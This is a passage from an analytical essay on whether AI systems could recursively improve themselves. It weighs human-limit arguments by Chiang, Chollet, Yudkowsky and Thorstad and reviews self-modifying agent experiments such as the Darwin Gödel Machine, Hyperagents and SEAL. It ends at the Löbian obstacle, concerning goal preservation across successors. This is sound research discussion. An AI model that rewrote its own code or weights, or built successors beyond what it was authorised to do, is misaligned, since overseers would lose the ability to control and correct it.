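If more research depends on teams, it matters whether some teams are better than others at thinking in general. Anita Woolley and colleagues tested this in 2010 with 699 people in groups of two to five. Each group did a variety of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgements. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in scores. They called this factor collective intelligence, by analogy with general cognitive ability in individuals.

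The correlation between a group's factor and its members' average intelligence was surprisingly low, at about 0.15. Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and shared the conversation more evenly. If this is right, an institution could become more capable by improving how its members work together, without recruiting cleverer people.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta challenged the finding in 2017. In their three studies with 312 people, individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no detectable effect from turn-taking or the number of women, both of which had seemed to help in the original study. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from Woolley's and later studies and argued that the evidence for a single general factor was weak. A 2021 analysis of 22 studies, with over 1,300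 groups, again supported the factor and found that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills, though Woolley and another of the original researchers took part in that analysis.

Whether groups have a general ability of this kind therefore remains uncertain. The experiments also compared small groups that worked together for a few hours, so they provide little evidence about laboratories that last for decades. None tested whether groups can use their ability to improve their own thinking.

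### How much came from added effort

Institutions have outpaced individuals mainly by adding people and money. The semiconductor industry increased its number of researchers 18-fold as progress became harder, which a student struggling with a difficult subject cannot do.

The equation gives a rough estimate of how much the added effort mattered. If λ is 1 and chip makers had kept their research effort at its 1971 level, the growth of chip density would have slowed from 35% to about 9% a year by 2014. Chips would have become about 1,100 times as dense, which is about 10 doublings instead of the actual 21 or so. Added effort therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the doublings. The rest came from research at the original level of effort, helped by earlier discoveries. Even a 1,100-fold gain is far larger than any that training or drugs have produced in a person.

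If λ is below 1, each extra researcher contributes less than the last. The supply of researchers is also limited. About 1% of American workers are researchers. If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, steady growth requires research effort to double just as often, and every worker would be a researcher within about 86 years if the workforce stayed the same size. Many talented people, especially in poorer countries, never get the chance to do research, and giving them that chance could postpone the slowdown for decades. After that, steady growth would require research productivity to stop falling, or something other than people to do more of the research.

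## Theoretical arguments from human limits to machine limits

If machines did research, research effort could keep growing after there were no more people to recruit. Machines that did AI research might also make the next machines better at that research. The main reason to doubt that this would lead to large improvements is that people have long tried to improve human minds and have achieved little in healthy adults.

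### The argument from human failure

The argument is strongest when it rests on the difficulty of the task rather than the limits of brains. Making a mind more intelligent may be too hard for any mind of roughly human ability, whether it runs on neurons or chips. If so, a machine of that ability would fail too, and Good's series of ever better machines would never start.

Ted Chiang made a similar argument in a 2021 New Yorker essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was arguing against the idea that programs could design better and better versions of themselves without end. Chiang notes that some people have IQs of 160, but none of them has learned how to raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than raising their own. Iodised salt is a partial counterexample,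 but it only prevents a deficiency and offers no way to keep improving.

Chiang also discusses compilers, the programs that translate the code people write into instructions a computer can run. Suppose a programmer writes a compiler that produces faster programs, then uses it to translate its own code, so that the compiler itself runs faster. Doing this again changes nothing, because the compiler has already applied every optimization the programmer put into it. The self-improvement stops after one step. Unlike a compiler, however, an AI that did research would look for new optimizations.

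François Chollet went further in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). Mind Matters (2018) quotes his claim that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence, and he takes this as proof that one person cannot do it in a lifetime. He thought civilisation as a whole would eventually create superhuman AI, but that this AI would be no more able than we are to create something greater than itself.

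However, few of the billions of people who have lived ever attempted the problem. Nobody had a programmable electronic computer before the 1940s, and only a tiny share of people have worked on AI since then, most of them with far weaker machines than today's. The record shows that the problem is too hard for one person with a pencil, and probably too hard for one person with a 1980s computer, but it is much weaker evidence about what a researcher with a modern data centre could do.

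### Whether human variation limits other minds

Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered most, people with very high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable, and would take over the world. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's retort: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky adds that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that even Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what other designs could do.

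Yudkowsky supports this with an argument from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes to work together, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would have all ten, so natural selection could rarely favour the combination. Complex abilities must therefore be nearly universal in a species, and people differ mainly through small adjustments to the same machinery. This fits the evidence that thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on IQ.

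The reply refutes the claim that no mind could be much more intelligent than the cleverest person, but not Chiang's argument, which is about what human-level minds can build.

The same is true of Yudkowsky's best-known reply, which applies the argument to chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzees have never built a rocket, so the argument would wrongly imply that people could not have reached the Moon. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* refers readers to another essay that calls this analogy deceptive. One reason to doubt it is that much of the gap between the species comes from culture, since a person who grew up alone in a forest would not build a rocket either. But chimpanzees raised in human homes have not learned to read or do science, so brains must matter too. The more serious problem is that evolution produced the human brain over millions of years, without any chimpanzee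 designing it. The analogy shows that much more capable minds are possible, but not that a less capable mind can create one.

Chollet doubted that general intelligence exists at all. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing if you average over every possible problem. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it irrelevant, because the real world is much more orderly than a random one. Take a simple rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

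(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the learning rule estimates the chance of heads at 151 / 227, or about 67%. A fixed estimate of 73% will do slightly better on a coin with that bias and worse on most others. The learning rule is more general, and a person who can also spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails is more general still. Yudkowsky is right that generality comes in degrees, and nothing in the theorem implies that people are the most general.

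Yudkowsky's most concrete example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017. People had been refining their understanding of the board game Go for well over two thousand years, but AlphaGo Zero learned it by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

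This refutes the general rule that a single machine cannot get far beyond what civilisation has achieved. Its implications for AI research are less clear. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing five games a day about 2,700 years. It could do this because a computer can simulate Go with little computation and determine the winner every time. Yudkowsky challenged Chollet to say how building an AI differs from winning a board game. The answer seems to be that testing a new AI design may take weeks of computing, and that no single score measures how intelligent the result is. That would make progress slower, though not impossible.

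### Individuals and civilisations

Chiang and Chollet both thought that recursive improvement happens in civilisations, and a recent paper supports this view. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of combining minds rather than from better individual brains. Language let knowledge accumulate, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the whole economy. Evans and his co-authors expect the next leap to come from societies of people and AI agents, not from a single giant mind.

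The development of AI since 2017 partly bears this out. Language models are very much a product of civilisation, because engineers at large companies trained them on an enormous amount of human writing, which Evans and colleagues describe as the accumulated output of human social thought. Yudkowsky had inferred from AlphaGo Zero that a general AI might instead teach itself to reason from scratch.

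Other developments favour Yudkowsky. In 2017, Chollet could accurately describe AI systems as highly specialised in tasks such as playing Go or sorting images. Since then, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AI has constructed a proof that a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Self-teaching has also returned in a modified form. Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that much recent progress comes from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and code. AlphaGo Zero learned in a similar way. Progress may be slower where no such check exists.

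The contrast between an individual and a civilisation also matters less for machines than for people. Suppose it takes 1,000 researchers to build a model that is as good at AI research as each of them. With enough computers, their company could run 1,000 copies of that model. Even if Chollet is right that a single mind cannot design a better one, the copies could still do so together. But they might not work well as a team, because identical copies might all make the same mistakes.

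Evans and colleagues also report that when models are trained to reason step by step, their reasoning often reads like an argument among people with different views. Encouraging this made the models more accurate. This supports the idea that good reasoning requires disagreement, but it also suggests that a single system can produce that disagreement. Groups also have drawbacks. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who chose their moves together, with help from four strong players. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that people combine their thinking inefficiently, because speech is slow.

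Jebari and Lundborg draw a different conclusion from human societies in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They argue that people vary more in techne, the ability to solve problems with tools and technology, than in intelligence. If machines surpass us in techne, the transition should therefore be prolonged rather than explosive, presumably because machines would have to progress from the level of the least capable people to that of the most capable. This is a fair reason to expect machines to overtake different people at different times. But the width of the human range is only the distance machines have to cover, and it doesn't show how fast they will cover it or what happens after they pass the most capable people.

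### Extendible methods and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers's first requirement for a chain of improving machines is that the method that produces the first human-level machine be extendible, meaning that people can easily improve it. He says brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular brain, may not be extendible, because a more accurate simulation of an average person would still be only as capable as that person.

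There is now good evidence that people can extend machine learning. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade, while better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result each year to about a third of the previous year's level. This is weaker evidence for the proportionality thesis, because spending on hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the same period, so people extended the method partly by paying more for it.

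Chalmers states the thesis more exactly for any measurable ability. Let G be a system's programming ability, for example, and let G′ be the programming ability of the best system it could create. The chain needs two conditions:

- For the people or machines at the start, G′ is greater than G, so they can create something better than themselves.
- If a later system has k times as much G as an earlier one, then it also has at least k times as much G′.

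Suppose people have a G of 100 and can create a system with 110. That system has 1.1 times their ability, so it can create one with at least 1.1 × 110 = 121, which can create one with at least 133.1, and so on. Chiang and Chollet deny that the first condition holds for individual minds of human ability. Diminishing returns would make the second false. For example, if the system with 110 can only create one with 115.5, it is 10% more capable than people, but its best creation is only 5% more capable than theirs.

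The table shows how much the outcome depends on the way returns diminish. Ability starts at 1, and the first gain in each column is 10%.

| Rounds | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Without end | No limit | No limit | 1.21 |

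In the last column, each gain is half the one before. Two rounds of steady 10% gains would raise ability almost as much as an infinite number of rounds in this series. In the middle column, the gain is 10% divided by the number of the round, and ability can grow without limit. But ability takes about 620 rounds to double and about 6 billion to reach ten times its starting level. We would therefore learn very little about what machines will be able to do this century from a proof that improvement never stops.

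Chalmers argues briefly for proportionality by suggesting that Turing was not vastly more able than an average person, yet he helped create the computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example is about design ability, not intelligence.

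Both objections seem right, but they leave the thesis unsupported rather than refuted. Chalmers also doesn't need it to hold forever, because if each round adds 10%, 49 rounds are enough for a hundredfold gain.

How long that takes depends on the length of a round. If each round took 25 years, like a human generation, 49 rounds would take over 1,200 years. They would take about 25 years at six months each, and less than a year at a week each. Ord calls this length the generation time and estimates that it ranges from seconds for changes to a model's scaffold, through months for a new training method, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips. The fastest loops probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes.

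Some versions of the theory predict infinite growth by a particular date. For example, if computer speed first doubles in two years, and the faster machines do the research for the next doubling in one year, then in six months, and so on, the total time is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Ord shows that this works only because the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every round takes at least a second, growth can be extremely fast but cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain in each round.

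### Why people find it hard to improve themselves

The argument from human failure depends on why people have failed. If the causes are specific to brains, the failure is poor evidence about machines. Five explanations are common, and some apply to machines more than others.

**Evolved trade-offs.** In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggest asking why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. One possible answer is that the brain uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, which mattered more when food was scarce. Another is that evolution favours traits that help people leave descendants, which may not be the traits that make them good at mathematics. Evolution also works by small steps, so it cannot reach a better design if every step on the way is worse.

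Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig, in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011), emphasise that improving one ability often makes something else worse. A bigger head makes birth more dangerous, and a woman who remembers almost every day of her life since her teens has told researchers that her memory exhausts her. If evolution has already balanced these trade-offs, a drug that improves one ability will tend to impair another.

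Engineers can accept drawbacks that evolution could not. A larger model uses more electricity, but its size isn't limited by food shortages or the width of the birth canal, as a brain's can be. Engineers can also skip the intermediate forms that evolution has to pass through, which is why, as Yudkowsky observes, people build with steel and wheels while no animal has steel bones. Machines have trade-offs too. For example, training a model on new tasks can make it worse at old ones.

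A version of Bostrom and Sandberg's question applies to a trained model: if a small change to its weights would make it better, why didn't training already make that change? Often training will have made it, or the change will help with one task and harm others. A model that looks for small improvements to its own weights may therefore find few, unless it has new data or a different goal. Larger gains are more likely to come from what training holds fixed, such as the size and design of the network, and changing those usually means building a successor.

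The physical limits on a brain's speed and size do not apply to machines. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and the fastest nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second. Chips run through more than a billion cycles a second, and signals in optical fibre travel over a million times faster than those in nerves. A skull has a fixed size, whereas a company can connect more computers. But a brain runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre uses hundreds of millions. Machines also depend on people to build more hardware, at least for now.

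**No access to one's own wiring.** Engineers' access to a language model's billions of weights is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because they can have access to the weights without understanding them. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the 302 neurons in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and they still cannot fully predict its behaviour from the map.

But improvement may not require understanding. Designs in the wheel experiment improved even though the students didn't understand them any better, and training improves a model without anyone knowing what most of the weights do. Access matters mainly because it lets a program make a change, measure the result and try again, millions of times if necessary.

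**People can't be copied for testing.** This is probably the most important difference. A trial with 20 people in each group can easily miss a gain of several IQ points, so researchers who study human enhancement can't find many tiny improvements and combine them. AI researchers can, by testing copies of a model on many problems. If two versions each solve about half the problems in a test, the margin of error for the difference between their success rates is about 31 percentage points with 20 problems each and about 1 point with 20,000.

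Small gains are worth finding if they add up. Seventy independent improvements of 1% would double performance, though no human trial of ordinary size could detect any one of them. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's progress in algorithms to many such small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs.

How much people can learn from a copy depends on the test they give it. If they choose whichever of 1,000 versions scores highest, some of its lead will be luck, and it may have improved only at the test. Genewein and colleagues consider the difficulty of evaluating each new version one of the most plausible reasons for self-improvement to stall. Testing a change to the training method is also expensive, because people have to train each version before they can examine it.

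An expert's knowledge takes decades to acquire and mostly disappears when the expert dies. Books preserve some of it, but every reader has to spend years learning it again. A copy of a model has all the original's abilities immediately, and Genewein and colleagues point out that copies can also share what they learn far faster than people can by talking.

Today's models use only part of this advantage. What a model works out in one conversation is usually lost by the next unless it saved a note. Companies also often train new models from scratch, reusing data and code from earlier models but not their weights. In this respect, AI development resembles human culture more than it resembles a single mind that keeps learning.

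### How far expertise can go

Even a machine without these limits might reach a point where no one could do a task any better. Kaj Sotala examined this possibility in *How feasible is the rapid development of artificial superintelligence?* (2017), using psychologists' research on human experts.

Experts seem to rely on two main abilities. One is recognising patterns they have seen before, as when a chess master sees at a glance that a king is in danger. The other is mental simulation, such as imagining how a fire will spread before deciding where to send the crew. Both depend on long practice, and people can fit only so much of it into a life. Simulation is also limited because people can keep only a few things in mind at once.

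Sotala argues that an AI could learn from far more examples than anyone could see in a lifetime, and could follow a simulation further and in more detail than a person can. These advantages have limits, because small errors grow in forecasts of complicated events such as wars and elections, and intelligence cannot supply missing information. But he concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human ability.

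His argument is persuasive for fields where practice gives quick, accurate feedback. It also explains why narrow gains might matter more for machines than for people. S.F. became extraordinary at remembering digits, but his memory for letters stayed ordinary. A machine might learn just as narrowly from each kind of practice, but it could train on thousands of kinds, or specialise in AI research alone. However, feedback in AI research is slow. A researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea works in a large model, and a machine would have to wait too.

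### Obstacles in the task itself

Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion rests mainly on obstacles that would affect any researcher. One is that the easy ideas run out first, which he insists is due to the problems themselves, not the minds working on them.

Thorstad also objects that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might speed up progress by 50 times, because they would still have to wait for their computers. His guess implies that about 2% of the work cannot go any faster. Yudkowsky and Thorstad therefore agree that bottlenecks limit the speedup, but disagree about how much of the work they affect. Chollet's claim that brains were never a significant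 bottleneck in designing AI is much harder to believe, since it implies that faster thinkers would hardly help.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of players' strength.

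The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 in the stronger player's favour, and a lead of 800 means about 100 to 1. Ord notes that the same progress is therefore linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning, and that nobody has shown which measure is more natural. Chalmers admits that his argument can likewise succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. A better measure would be how quickly a system can do AI research, because people could then check whether a system that does this research twice as fast produces a successor that is twice as fast again.

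Finally, Thorstad thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He mainly criticises the prediction that machines will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and the theoretical arguments do not come close to establishing that. Less dramatic predictions need less evidence. If each round of improvement adds 10% to ability, ability doubles in eight rounds, and the easy improvements might well last that long. A thousandfold gain takes 73 rounds, and the later rounds would still have to add 10% each after the easy improvements had run out.

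## Experiments with AI systems that modify themselves

Theory does not settle how many improvements a machine could make before the easy ones ran out. Researchers have begun to test this on a small scale, with AI systems that change their own answers, scaffold, weights or procedure for making later changes.

### Revising an answer

In the simplest loop, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. Self-Refine, a 2023 method, uses a single model for all three steps. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that Self-Refine's gains run out within a few rounds. It also cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside feedback often made it worse.

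Outside feedback does not always keep an AI system improving. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave coding agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs. After the first round, some agents received no information about their previous attempt, some saw the attempt, and others also saw which tests it had failed. The three groups did about equally well, and in pilot runs the rate of improvement collapsed almost immediately. Some levelling off is unavoidable in such an experiment because the bugs that remain after the first round are the hard ones.

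### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A change to the scaffold lasts longer than a revised answer. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody knows how to prove this for a real AI agent. A new search tool, for example, might help or hinder a coding agent, depending on how the model uses it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests changes instead of requiring proof that they will help.

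Their system starts with one coding agent, made of a language model and a short scaffold written in Python. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for editing files, which can only view or overwrite a whole file at a time. The model's weights never change. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only the starting agent.
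2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the scaffold.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and then more if it passes this stage.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. The parent stays there too.

The system favours parents that have high scores and few offspring. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

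weight = s / (1 + n), where s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four such offspring gets a weight of 0.5 / 5 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no offspring gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. A human engineer might have made the same kinds of changes. For example, one agent rewrote the editing tool so that it could replace a particular piece of text, and later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model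 choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, each new agent replaces the last | 23.0% | 14.0% |

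The version in which the starting agent makes every change tests whether the improvement is recursive, because the agent doing the editing never gets better. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot, so most of the improvement did not depend on recursion. The remaining gain suggests that better coding agents also make better changes to themselves. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the starting agent made every change. This is only modest evidence, because the SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version, and the full system cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each reduced version.

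Removing the archive did much more damage, and the agent hardly improved. Much like a person, it could not return to older versions of itself. In the full run, two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents. The archive let the system build on them anyway, and also return to older agents when a newer one led to no further improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine partly builds successors. It counts as self-modification in that the weights stay the same, but each agent edits a copy of itself, an outside program tests the copy, and the original remains available. The results are better evidence for the value of copying and testing than for a mind's ability to rework itself in place.

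Some of the improvements also helped with other models and benchmarks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model used during the run, the starting scaffold solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one solved 59.5%. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the starting scaffold's score. But the scaffold developed on Polyglot with a different model raised the Polyglot scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each.

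Much of the gain seems to come from repairing deficits in the starting scaffold. Zhang and colleagues deliberately began with a bare one, and the newer Claude did no better in it than the older one, which suggests that the scaffold was limiting the newer model. Their best agent on SWE-bench roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent, but not the best commercial ones. They also acknowledge that newer models can do well on these tests with simpler scaffolds.

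### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine proposes improvements using a procedure that people wrote and its agents cannot change. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the strongest follow-up that year, made this procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a program with one part that does a task and another, the meta agent, that rewrites both parts. Over many rounds, meta agents added a written memory of what earlier versions had tried and tools for tracking which changes had worked.

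Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the Polyglot coding benchmark, but they were no better at coding than the original system. To test far transfer, the researchers first let hyperagents improve at two tasks, predicting which papers a conference had accepted and designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the meta agents and gave them 50 rounds to produce agents for an unrelated task, which was to grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

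The best resulting agents agreed with expert graders on 63% of solutions. With the same number of rounds, the original meta agent's typical result was 0%, with an interval up to 13%. Transferring only the experienced meta agent gave 62%, almost the full benefit, while transferring only its task agent gave 10%. Skill at making improvements therefore carried over to a new subject, a wider transfer than most trials of human mental training have found.

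The comparison with 0% exaggerates the benefit, because the starting agent failed only by giving its answers in the wrong format. Part of what transferred may have been skill at fixing problems of that kind. The advantage also faded over time. After 200 rounds in which the meta agents could keep changing, experienced hyperagents reached 64% and new ones 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Starting from a good grading program that people had designed, an experienced hyperagent raised accuracy on the full test from 56% to 60%. *Hyperagents* therefore does not claim to have shown self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

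Other follow-ups change how the search works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent partly by the success of its descendants, because an agent can be good at fixing bugs but bad at producing better agents.

### Training on self-written data

A model can also help change its own weights by writing the material it trains on. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues tested this with a system called SEAL in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage, lists facts that follow from it, and trains on the passage and the list. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

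SEAL also trains the model to write more useful lists. The model writes five lists for each passage, and a separate copy of the model trains on each one. The researchers' program keeps the list used to train the copy that answers the most questions correctly, and the original model then trains to write more lists like it. The table shows the share of questions that a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered correctly.

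| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passages and its own lists, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passages and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passages and its own lists, after practice | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passages alone helped almost not at all. After two rounds of practice, the model's own lists were at least as useful to it as those of GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. SEAL is recursive in a limited way, because the model gets better at learning from passages it has not yet seen, but further rounds of practice helped less and less.

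In another experiment, an even smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5% after it practised making these choices. However, the test had only eight puzzles, all of which the researchers knew the model could solve with the right settings, and the model solved all eight when trained with a recipe designed by people.

SEAL is also prone to what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When the model learned one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it did not collapse. This happens because the same weights store many things, so an adjustment that helps with one passage can disturb what the model learned from another. A system that improved itself this way for long enough could lose old abilities as fast as it gained new ones.

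Newer methods reduce the damage. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a model to choose which of its layers each update should change, with a reward of the form

reward = gain on the new passage − λ × loss on earlier passages

where λ sets how much forgetting matters. They report that the model learned more and kept more than it did with ordinary training on one passage after another.

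Two other methods rely on a frozen copy of the model from before the update. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), the copy generates questions and answers from its existing knowledge, and the new model trains on these along with the new material. *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (Cho, Chunara and Cha, 2026) instead uses the old model's answers to detect updates that conflict with its earlier behaviour, and shrinks those updates. This method prevented a larger share of the forgetting in larger models. People have no equivalent of either method because they can't save a copy of their earlier mind.

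### The limit set by self-judgement

SEAL used questions with correct answers supplied by people. Without such answers, a model has to judge its own work and can learn from it only to the extent that it can distinguish good work from bad.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of its 40 errors, 30 are slips that it catches when it checks its answers, and 10 come from a false assumption that it also uses when checking. It discards the 30 slips and trains on the other 70 answers. If the training works perfectly, the model will be right about 60 / 70 = 86% of the time. Another round will not help, because the model's checks miss all the remaining errors. The model may even become more confident in those errors.

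The first round helps because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Zweiger and colleagues argue that a model that rewards itself can improve only as far as its current ability to evaluate allows. A model that doesn't check its output at all may get worse. In what is known as model collapse, models train on the unfiltered output of earlier models, rare kinds of text gradually disappear, and each generation becomes less varied.

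An outside check avoids the problem when one is available, as with the results of AlphaGo Zero's games and the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests. A model might also improve its judgement by training as a judge, but it would still need a source of correct verdicts to learn from.

### Fixed and growing sets of changes

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues offer a more general explanation of why gains level off. They argue that a system can keep improving only if the set of changes available to it grows.

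If quality runs from 0 to 1 and a system starts at 0.4, its later gains cannot total more than 0.6, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Picking the best answer from several agents gets the system to the best available result sooner, but does not make a better result available. For that, the system needs to become able to make new kinds of changes. For example, an agent might write a script that runs each test in isolation, which would let it check repairs it could not check before.

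On this view, an agent with frozen weights can keep improving for a while by extending its scaffold, but not forever if, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume, any given set of weights has some best achievable result. A growing set of changes is not enough by itself to escape this limit, because each new tool might add less than the last. The researchers say the gains must stay above some fixed minimum. Strictly speaking, shrinking gains can also add up without limit, but often too slowly to matter.

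The argument is sound but nearly true by definition. Nobody can list all the changes an agent could make, so the main evidence that this set had grown would be continued improvement. Scores on a test marked out of 100 will also level off near the top, however capable the system becomes.

The distinction is clearer in an experiment small enough to check completely. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, used programs made of seven logic gates, each AND, OR or XOR, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible programs. A repair agent, a simple search procedure rather than a language model, had to find the one that matched a hidden target.

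Trying programs blindly took 1,094 attempts on average. A second version of the agent received an example of what each failed program got wrong and skipped any program that would fail on the same example. It needed about 10 attempts. Despite this hundredfold improvement in search, both versions could solve exactly the same 2,187 problems. When Lu let the agent edit only four of the gates, it could solve 3⁴ = 81 problems, and no improvement in search could have increased that number. Letting it edit the other three gates as well increased it to 2,187.

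Better search is much harder to tell from wider reach in real agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined 401 sessions of software development with AI and found that the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. That decline is consistent with agents drawing on a fixed set of possible changes, but over 9,000 sessions from before AI tools show the same decline among human programmers. Perhaps both people and agents make smaller changes as a job nears completion.

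The bug-fixing experiment gives better evidence that more agents are no substitute for more capable ones. It compared 30 runs, which used two models from one company and three kinds of feedback. On 23 of the 55 bugs, more than half the runs failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. Models from different companies might have made more varied mistakes, but the experiment did not test this.

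The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence on the other side. When the starting agent made every change, gains tapered off quickly, whereas the full system kept improving for longer. New tools may have made new changes possible, although better search would produce the same pattern. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it ran. This approach beat more rigid methods with a strong model but lost to them with a medium one, as we would expect if the model limits what a scaffold can add.

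Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a direct test but have not run it. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add features to the scaffold one at a time, and count how many tasks the agent could solve at least once in many attempts. If that number kept rising, the scaffold would be expanding the set of tasks the agent can solve, not only speeding up its search. An agent that can write any program could also get around the limit of frozen weights by writing one that trains a new model, given enough computing power, though this would be successor-building.

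### The Löbian obstacle

A system that keeps changing itself might also change its goals. The Gödel machine was supposed to prevent this by proving that each change served its existing goals. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem with relying on proof when the new version reasons the same way as the old one. They called it the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

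Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The agent cannot check every future action in advance, because the successor will meet situations that the agent has not foreseen.
2. It therefore wants to prove a general principle: whenever the axioms prove that an action is safe, the action really is safe.
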